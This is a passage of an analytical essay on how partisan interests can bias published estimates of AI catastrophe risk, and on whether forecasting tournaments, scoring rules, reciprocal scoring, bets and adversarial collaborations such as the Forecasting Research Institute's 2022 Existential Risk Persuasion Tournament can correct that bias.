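# Adversarial collaborations and forecasting tournaments as correctives for partisan estimates of AI risk

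## Why risk estimates from interested parties are distrusted, and two proposed remedies

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, in most cases human extinction or a collapse on a similar scale, usually by a set date such as 2100. Researchers, campaigners and company executives publish them, and lawmakers hear them in debates about regulation. Many of those who publish them gain or lose by being believed. Psychologists have developed two research designs that might correct for this. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose methods and tests in advance and then do the research together, often with a neutral moderator. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score them on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has applied both designs to AI risk since 2022.

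A campaign group that asks for money or a law because AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone usually produced that estimate itself. Such an estimate is partisan, meaning that it comes from someone who gains or loses if people believe it. Car insurers also have a stake in their own estimates, since they use them to set premiums, but a rival or regulator can recalculate those estimates from accident records. Nobody can do the same for AI extinction, because there are no past cases to count, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and no theory to calculate from. Asteroid impacts are easier, because physics and the record of small strikes give a usable figure for large ones, but forecasters of AI extinction have to rely on judgment. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also finds little empirical evidence,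 but allows that expert judgment may be the best evidence available. An estimate is therefore about as reliable as the judgment of whoever gave it, so it's fair to ask who that is and what they want.

Some critics compare such requests to a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky (2007) named in *Pascal's Mugging*. In Bostrom's (2009) version, *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is therefore 99 days, and Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet. However small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can offer a larger prize. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes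 Again* replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub persuades Pascal's descendant that buying a pint has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives. The critics say that people who campaign about AI risk argue in the same way, relying on an enormous stake and a probability that nobody can check.

Defenders of AI safety work answer that the risk is too likely for the comparison to Pascal's wager to hold. People who work on AI safety give figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats these as ordinary probabilities of the kind people reason about every day. Another post there, *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), rejects this answer but agrees that the work is justified. Suppose God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in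 exchange for your wallet. The stranger is still a mugger even though hell is 50% likely, because the relevant probability is the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome. The post considers the chance that AI safety work changes the outcome high enough to justify doing it.

Both replies seem right about the arithmetic, but neither addresses whether the source can be trusted. In Bostrom's story the victim chooses the probability and the mugger supplies only the prize, whereas in the AI debate one person often supplies both. A 10% risk is not a Pascalian long shot, but only for a listener who already accepts the 10%. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected more plainly that you can't assume someone with so obvious an incentive to lie is telling the truth.

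Companies increasingly face the same suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies had to gain from such warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, charged that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Companies that play down the risk have an equally clear interest, since they sell more under lighter rules. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, describes hardware makers publicly rebutting the warnings while investors lobby over regulation. These sources are commentary, and it is easy to allege a motive on either side.

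Suspicion alone also proves less than people tend to think. Suppose someone would announce 10% whether the danger looked large or small to them. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the odds they already held by the ratio

P(speaker says 10% | risk is high) / P(speaker says 10% | risk is low).

For this speaker the likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener's odds don't change. The claim gives the listener no new information, and so no reason to think the risk is low. Going further requires working out how a speaker's stake affects their estimate.

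### Five channels of source bias

Source bias is error in an estimate that comes from the estimator's interests, how they were selected, or the people around them. It can arise in at least five ways.

1. Strategic reporting. A person gives a number they don't believe, because of what it will bring them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described the temptation in a seminar that the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) led, *Edge Master Class 2015*: an intelligence analyst who is 95% sure may say 100%, because whoever says 100% and turns out right becomes the person everyone consults.
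2. Motivated reasoning. The stake bends the belief itself, and the person then reports it in good faith. When a tournament asked whether medical teams would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, some forecasters, Tetlock recalled, heard an accusation that Israel had killed Arafat and answered no, and the teams did find evidence of polonium.
3. Selection. The people who enter a field, or whom others invite to speak for it, lean one way from the start. A belief that AI can change the world is one of the main reasons for becoming an AI researcher, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, so a poll of AI researchers misses many of the people who doubt it.
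4. Shared assumptions and deference within a circle. If ten members of a close community take their figure from the same admired colleague, a survey counts ten opinions where there is really one.
5. Choices by the organiser or funder. Whoever runs a study picks the questions, the wording and the participants, and a researcher who adds a few unrelated items to a questionnaire can make a well-known reasoning error appear or vanish.

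Evidence against one of these sources of bias is often no evidence against another. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists the motives that cynics ascribe to AI companies: advertising how powerful their products are, distracting from present harms, or bringing about rules that leave only a few large firms in business. Alexander calls all of these stories clearly false, partly because the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is decent evidence against strategic reporting but not against selection. It may even support selection, since people who already thought AI would be immensely powerful are the most likely to found an AI company. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction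 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Company pay can't explain that result, though selection into AI research might explain part of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several of these channels push estimates of AI risk up. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which a high "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. They leave underestimation aside on the ground that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in political argument, but it isn't much use for judging how large the risk is, because every channel can also push estimates down. An engineer whose savings are in AI shares has a reason to think the danger is remote, and if the most alarmed people refuse to work at AI companies, the calmer ones will speak for the industry.

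This problem persists because outside events don't correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if a community of election forecasters were biased toward incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against a record of past extinctions in the same way. A remedy therefore has to change the forecasters or the procedure before the outcome is known.

### Where the two remedies come from

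The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew up a protocol for adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual round of critique, reply and rejoinder. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) described it, with a worked case, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new, but four months later they apologized in an *Erratum* (2001) because Edwin Locke had told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done much the same thing in 1988.

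The 2001 dispute concerned Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who was bright, outspoken and had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In earlier experiments, most people had judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked about frequencies ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?") and used a phrase that readers couldn't mistake for "bank tellers plus feminists". Kahneman expected the error to persist. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

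In the first experiment, which included one unrelated "filler" item, the average guess was 24.6 bank tellers in 100, but a separate group guessed 40.2 for bank tellers who were also feminists, under Hertwig's wording, so the error appeared. Hertwig then proposed a version with no filler, and the error disappeared, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman proposed a third version with five fillers and a ranking task, and the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Each man had designed an experiment that favoured his own side, and if either had worked alone, readers might have seen only one of them. The two still disagreed afterwards, though each conceded a limit to his own claim.

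Forecasting tournaments grew out of a different frustration. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. He began to collect predictions that events could prove right or wrong. By 2005 he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who had done barely better than chance. The study wasn't yet a tournament. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had no public contest to win, and that Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would take part.

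In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete to forecast the answers to more than 200 questions, on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil and clashes in the East China Sea. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda dispute. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The word now means a generalist with a record of accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The original superforecasters included many software engineers but few political scientists. The project paid all its forecasters the same regardless of accuracy, so they competed for reputation.

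Forecasting tournaments are meant first to discourage strategic reporting. A pundit who says that something "might happen" could mean 10% or 90%, and can always claim afterwards that it nearly happened or still will. In a tournament, forecasters must give a probability and a date, and the scoring formula gives them their best expected score when they report what they believe. Tetlock hoped this would also reduce motivated reasoning, since a flattering belief lowers a forecaster's score just as a lie does. Choosing forecasters by their record is meant to address selection, because someone can have a good record on oil prices and elections without caring about AI. There is more reason to doubt that this works. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting as a hobby attracts people who already worry about AI, because it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a leading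 concern.

Adversarial collaboration addresses sources of bias that scoring does not. An opponent doesn't share the group's assumptions and has good reason to challenge them. Neither side controls the study design, so neither can quietly choose the version that suits it. An arbiter also records in advance what each side predicts and how it would interpret an unwelcome result, which makes motivated reasoning harder once the results are in.

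FRI draws on both traditions. Tetlock is its president, and the economist Ezra Karger is its research director. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that debates about AI policy already rest on unstated forecasts, and that people need a reference set of probabilities to disagree with. For its first large study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, FRI recruited superforecasters and domain experts. The experts were chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or nuclear war and needed no forecasting record. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, FRI wanted to find out whether disagreements about these risks could be resolved. In 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for which it chose participants from the two ends of the range of risk estimates.

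Tetlock outlined a combination of the two methods in 2015. Two rival camps would each write ten or twenty questions that they expected to answer better than the other side, and a camp would win clearly if it did better on both sets. Eminent people are hard to recruit because their admirers already expect them to win, so they can plausibly keep or damage their reputations but not improve them. The people whose estimates most need checking therefore have the least reason to take part.

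Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known. For oil prices, that can take only months. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 could never be scored if extinction happened, and otherwise would be scored too late to reward or embarrass most of the people now making them.

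## How forecasts are scored and paid for when the outcome lies decades away

Most forecasting tournaments use a formula that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. A forecaster gives an event a probability f. Afterwards the organiser sets x to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it didn't, and computes the Brier score, (f − x)². A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

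Suppose the forecaster's real belief is p. The score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report f appears only in the first term on the right, which is smallest when f = p. Statisticians call a formula that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking formulas reward dishonesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and x, its expected value would be p + f(1 − 2p), and anyone who thought the event less likely than not would minimise it by reporting 0%.

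The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. The expected score, p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), has slope p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only at f = p. In practice, the logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which good forecasts on other questions can offset, but a log score of minus infinity.

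Both proofs assume that forecasters want the best expected score, and a prize for the top rank can break that assumption. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event has a 1% chance, and the organiser gives one prize for the best score on that question. Anyone who reports 0% will beat everyone who reports 1% in 99 cases out of 100. Spreading the prize over many questions reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

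### When the forecaster has an outside stake

The proofs also assume that the forecaster wants nothing except a good score. Now suppose that they gain if the number is high. The organiser pays them s dollars times the negative of their Brier score (plus a fixed fee, so that nobody ends up owing money). Someone else, or their own standing among friends, rewards them with b dollars per unit of probability reported, where one unit is the whole distance from 0 to 100%. Their expected payoff, leaving out the fee, is

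−s[(f − p)² + p(1 − p)] + bf.

Setting the slope, −2s(f − p) + b, to zero gives the best report:

f = p + b/(2s).

If s = $100 and b = $20, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% does best by reporting 1% plus 20/200, or 11%. Exaggerating by ten percentage points costs them $1 in expected score and earns them $2 from outside. Readers would see an estimate eleven times what the forecaster believes, even though the contest used a proper scoring rule.

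The size of the exaggeration depends on the ratio of b to s. If the organiser raises s to $10,000, the same forecaster reports 1.1%. Keeping the error to a tenth of a percentage point requires s to be 500 times b, which is affordable when the outside stake is a little prestige. But if each extra percentage point in a published estimate brought a campaign group $1,000 in donations, b would be $100,000 and s would have to be $50 million.

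A stake in low numbers pulls reports down in the same way, except that a report can't go below zero. At s = $100, an interest of just $2 per unit would lead someone who believes 1% to report 0%. The log score reduces this distortion because it is so steep near zero. With the same dollar figures, the forecaster who wanted a high number would report about 1.25% instead of 11%, because reporting 11% would cost about $8 in expected score for a gain of $2. The forecaster who wanted a low number would never report exactly zero.

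An organiser who can't afford a large s can try to reduce b. Anonymous forecasters earn no credit with their friends for a dramatic number, and when the organiser publishes only the group's median, one person's exaggeration hardly changes it. Neither measure helps with a public figure whose estimate matters because people know it is theirs.

### Why scores barely separate small probabilities

Estimates of 1% and 0.1% for the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten, which could decide whether an expensive law is worth passing. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the two forecasters' Brier scores differ by about 0.0001, so if payments vary with the score at $100 per point, their payments differ by about one cent.

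| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

By comparison, giving 70% instead of 60% to an ordinary event that happens improves a forecaster's Brier score by 0.07, about 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten on every tail risk in a tournament and make up for it with one good guess about an election.

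The log score separates forecasts of 1% and 0.1% more than the Brier score does, but not by enough to settle much unless the event occurs. If it doesn't occur, the gap is 0.009, which is about 90 times the Brier gap but still small beside the 0.15 between forecasts of 70% and 60% for an event that happens. If it does occur, the 0.1% forecaster scores worse by 2.3.

The main difficulty is that the absence of an unlikely event is weak evidence about how unlikely it was. If forecasters dispute whether an event has a 1% or 0.1% probability and it does not happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If a hundred independent questions of this kind all resolved the same way, the ratio would be only about 2.5. Reaching a ratio of 15 would take about 300 questions, far more than any tournament on existential risk has had.

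The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament, shows the effect in practice. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and about quantities that move slowly. The rule will score well on questions like these until a large change occurs.

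### Why nobody can pay on extinction itself

Delay alone would undermine the incentive to report honestly. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2100 is worth about $2.70 in 2026, so s in the formula falls from 100 to 2.7, while donations and attention arrive immediately. The forecaster with b = $20 would then report 100%, and even b = $1 would raise their report from 1% to about 20%.

Worse, the organiser can pay only if people survive. A forecaster who cares about money they can collect will ignore outcomes in which everyone is dead. Their expected payment is then −s(1 − p)f², and the best report is 0% whatever they believe. The log score has the same defect. So a contest that promised to pay out in 2100 would reward forecasters for reporting a risk of 0%, even if they believed it was 50%.

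Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that good short-term proxies for outcomes decades away are hard to find. They propose supplementing accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments, including judgments about which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents the most developed version of this idea. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared error of that prediction grows. The organiser can pay as soon as the forecasts are in. FRI later used the method for some prizes in its 2022 tournament.

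Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* uses the idea of a Schelling point to explain why guessing what other people will say should produce the truth. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it too. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

Forecasters can also agree on an answer without doing serious work, as Karger and colleagues illustrate with a question about deaths from pandemics over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three agree. Agreement on any of the three figures is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Agreement on 0 or 100 million is ruled out if Anna always does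 the serious work, the other two know that somebody does, and everyone expects such work to lead all of them to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves.

The last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, because people who have spent years on the subject still disagree. That disagreement is the reason for holding tournaments on it.

A second model in the paper makes the problem easier to see. The forecaster cares a little about the truth, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. Their best report is the weighted average

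f = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone receives an unbiased signal about the truth. Each person then expects the others' average to match their own estimate, so the two parts of the formula agree and people report what they believe. But someone who believes 10% and expects the others to say 1% would report 5.5% if α and π are equal, and 1% if only the prize matters to them. In the model, a larger prize leads people to put in more effort, but it also moves a dissenter's report closer to what they expect others to say.

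Reciprocal scoring discourages a campaigner from reporting 50% for effect, since that forfeits the prize. Its main weakness as a remedy for source bias is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the other group's forecasts, whether or not those forecasts are accurate. It therefore pays a lone forecaster who has noticed something real to keep quiet about it. If both groups come from the same circle and share its assumptions, each can also predict the other very well while both are wrong.

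Karger and colleagues discuss several of these dangers. They expect forecasters with good records to trust one another's judgment, and so to have little reason to adjust for other people's biases. They rely on large teams to deal with private information, such as an untranslated article that one person has read. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams work for articles but don't help much with an unpopular way of weighing evidence that everyone has already read. The paper suggests visible contributions to team discussion, prizes for written reasoning, anonymous team membership and more than two teams to counter laziness and collusion.

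The researchers also tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 423 people to compete on Brier scores and 428 to compete on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. The five best in each of these groups won $100 each. The remaining 433 people entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the Brier group did better by a small but statistically significant margin, scoring −0.61 against −0.51 for the reciprocal group.

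Rewarding participants for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked nearly as well as rewarding them for predicting the actual outcomes. The questions suited this method, however, because they would resolve within four weeks, everyone could look up the current figures, and participants had good reason to think the superforecasters would be about right. The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87, well ahead of everyone else, but no comparable panel exists for questions about extinction.

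The second test used a question that was closer to unanswerable. In August 2020 Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020, and the researchers took this convergence as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But the same forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked, and their errors show that teams can agree closely on which policies work while badly misjudging the epidemic. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

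An anonymous survey afterwards asked the forecasters, who had been chosen for skill, whether they had been sincere. Seven of the 19 who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. They did this even though they had far less at stake in the question than people who work on AI risk have in that subject.

### The Bayesian truth serum

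Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) also pays people by comparing them with one another, but without paying them to agree. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each option. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The formula for this part of the score is

ln(actual share choosing the answer / average predicted share),

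with a geometric mean for the average. A separate part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose respondents are asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 5%. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes and 80% will say no, but the actual shares are 30% and 70%. Yes was more common than predicted, so everyone who chose it scores ln(30/20), about +0.41, despite being in the minority. Those who said no score ln(70/80), about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted.

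This method should draw out honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who thinks the risk is high usually expects more people to share that view than a sceptic would. To them, their true opinion is therefore the one whose popularity the crowd is most likely to underestimate, so it is also their best answer. Choice matching, a related method, scores respondents partly on the predictions of other people who chose the same option. Karger and colleagues cite 2017 work by Frank and others that found Prelec's method improved honesty in online surveys.

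The theory requires a large group of respondents who share similar background assumptions and trust a formula that few of them will understand. A bloc of campaigners could also secretly agree to answer yes, which would make that answer surprisingly common and earn them all a bonus. The more basic limit is that the method was designed for questions about private opinion, where no outside answer exists. If a whole profession sincerely overrates a danger, the serum will elicit that opinion but won't correct the error.

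### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A bet would make forecasters lose money for being wrong, but *Betting on bad futures* points out that someone who bets on doom can't collect after winning. It describes a 2012 proposal by the economist Garett Jones to avoid this problem. The other bettor pays the believer in doom at the start, and the believer repays the money with interest if the world still exists.

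In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of human extinction from AI, that unaligned AI would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) reports that he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and that Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to that date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second wager on the same terms, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and agreed to repay $500.

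The pessimist's probability of doom can't be read off these terms alone, because the bet also works as a loan. Let q be that probability, and suppose that the pessimist values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017. They gain $100 and expect to repay $200 × (1 − q), so the bet is attractive if q is above 50%. But a dollar now is normally worth more than one later. With a real interest rate of 2% over 13 years, the threshold falls to about 35%. At about 5.5% it falls to zero, because a debt at that rate doubles in 13 years. Someone who thought AI was perfectly safe but had debts at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side and break even.

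The bet therefore measures the pessimist's borrowing costs as well as their beliefs. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no financial reason to accept the optimist's terms, however certain they are of doom. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay the money many years later, and will probably ask for better terms to cover the risk. For sums like $100, publicity is likely to matter more than money to both sides. Caplan mentions a perfect public betting record, which Yudkowsky respected, and a campaigner might happily lose $100 to show commitment. In the earlier formula, s is tiny and b may be large. Raising the stakes would make the bet more informative but also make default more likely.

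### Does paying for accuracy make partisans more honest?

Political scientists have tested payments for accuracy on American voters, who often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment has risen, in ways that make their own party look better. If small payments reduce the disagreement, some of it did not reflect what voters believed.

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two national surveys from George W. Bush's presidency, with 618 respondents in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five questions about matters like the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit that made it hard to look up the answers. Some respondents got $1 or $2 per correct answer. The paper measures bias as the share of errors that suited the respondent's party minus the share that didn't. Bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment (39.6% against 28.1%) and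 6.1 with it.

Instead of being paid, some respondents in the 2008 survey read a message saying that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points in the untreated group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message, which might encourage organisers who can't afford prizes. But both treatments were about half as effective when the questions mentioned President Bush by name, a difference that could have been due to chance.

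Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found similar results in two further experiments. They placed answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average Republican answer and the average Democratic one. A lottery ticket for each correct answer cut the gap from 12% of the scale to 5%, and direct payments of between 10 cents and $1 cut it from 15% to 6%. Payments of $1 per answer cut it by 80%. When the researchers also offered a smaller payment for admitting ignorance, respondents chose "don't know" 46% of the time, compared with 15% when that option was available but unpaid.

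That last result complicates the idea that partisans know the truth and lie about it. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, point out that payments can't separate two explanations for partisan answers. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Barack Obama might say it rose, to support the party. Another Republican might have no idea and guess from a belief that Democrats manage the economy badly. A dollar could lead the first to answer more honestly and the second to think more carefully, and either change would shrink the partisan gap. If people were mainly hiding facts they knew, payment should also produce more correct answers. In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, it clearly did so in 2004 but not in 2008. The 2008 message left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at about 33%, and reduced bias mostly by moving errors from one side to the other.

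Later work by one of the same researchers points to ignorance as the explanation for the partisan gap. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, varied the wording of nine politically charged questions, such as where Obama was born. With typical commercial-poll wording, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to pick the correct answer when it suited their party. Adding a "don't know" option and telling people that not knowing was fine reduced the gap to 21 points, without any payment for accuracy. Counting only correct answers that people were confident of roughly halved the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the inflated gap comes from partisan guessing by people who don't know the answer.

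People do sometimes misreport deliberately. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment in which Schaffner and Luks showed people uncaptioned photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which had more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. It's hard to see how errors of memory or inference could explain those answers.

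Some beliefs hardly respond to incentives. In another experiment that Bullock and Lenz review, Berinsky let some respondents finish a survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% endorsed the rumour with the offer and 44% without it. Five minutes may be too weak an incentive to prove much, but the result is what you'd expect if most who endorsed the rumour believed it.

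These experiments are good evidence that modest rewards can reduce insincere and careless answers, but weak evidence that rewards can correct a biased belief. A scoring rule rewards people for reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever shaped that belief. It can also encourage them to think harder, but most survey respondents had hardly thought about the federal debt before, while someone who has argued for ten years that AI risk is 20%, or that it's nonsense, has already thought about it a lot. The voters also had little to gain from a partisan answer, perhaps just the pleasure of cheering for their side, so a dollar could outweigh it.

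Fund managers are a closer match for professionals with settled views, since their careers depend on returns. In a 2017 study that Bullock and Lenz also review, Wintoki and Xi found that managers put disproportionate amounts into companies run by people who shared their politics. The preference shifted about 7% of assets, lowered average returns and made the funds more volatile. It was weaker among experienced managers and at larger firms, but it persisted in a job where mistakes lose money every year.

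## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

FRI's first large study asked people for careful forecasts of human extinction, although nobody could be rewarded for predicting it correctly. Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his probabilities for the main threats to humanity, including 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century. Many people quoted the table, though it was one person's judgment on several specialised subjects. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls finding little else besides scattered reports and a survey filled in quickly by people at a conference.

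The tournament, known as the XPT, ran from June to 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the forecasters' views may have changed since.

### Participants, questions and stages

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's own pages, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a post on the AI forecasts that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers must be reversed, because a table in Hadshar's post shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI.

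FRI approached many of the superforecasters personally and also advertised on the forum where they coordinate their work. Three of them told Karger they wouldn't enjoy the exercise because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. To recruit experts, FRI wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged from each applicant's publications and work history whether they counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. FRI wanted the mix of experts to match the mix of questions, so it took more specialists in AI than in climate change. Only about ten specialised in nuclear risk.

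Karger calls the group of experts a convenience sample, meaning that it consists of those who were willing to take part and doesn't represent experts in general. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quotes a passage from the institute's full study, which reports that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts may therefore partly reflect that movement's views.

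Participants forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of all people died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. FRI had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to human extinction. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

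The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions on an online platform and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

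Participants also explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. The sequence of stages lets researchers distinguish participants' beliefs before the debate from their beliefs after it. But the second stage may have made persuasion harder, because participants met their opponents only after working out a position with their own side.

### What FRI paid for

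For shorter-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. It also paid cash prizes for the explanations and comments that teammates voted most useful. FRI wanted to reward arguments that improved other people's forecasts, but on a question about 2100, teammates could judge only whether an argument seemed good.

On the long-run questions, each participant gave their own forecast and two predictions, one of what the superforecasters would say and one of what the experts would say. FRI paid for the accuracy of the two predictions, using the reciprocal scoring that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had recommended for such questions. It didn't pay for participants' own forecasts, which Karger says the published results mostly use.

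The organiser's payment for accuracy (*s* in the formula for a forecaster with an outside stake) was zero for the XPT forecasts that people now quote. An expert who wanted to raise the alarm could have reported 30% while believing 3%, and lost no money. This is easy to miss because Hadshar's post describes the tournament's long-run forecasts as incentivised.

Other features of the design gave some protection, since most participants knew their teammates only by anonymous usernames and FRI reported medians. But a median does not protect against a view that half the group shares, whether they hold it because of the evidence or because the people around them do.

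### What the two groups forecast

The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts for almost everything. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The expert medians in the first two rows are for all the experts, and those in the other rows are for specialists in the subject, where the tournament had them.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
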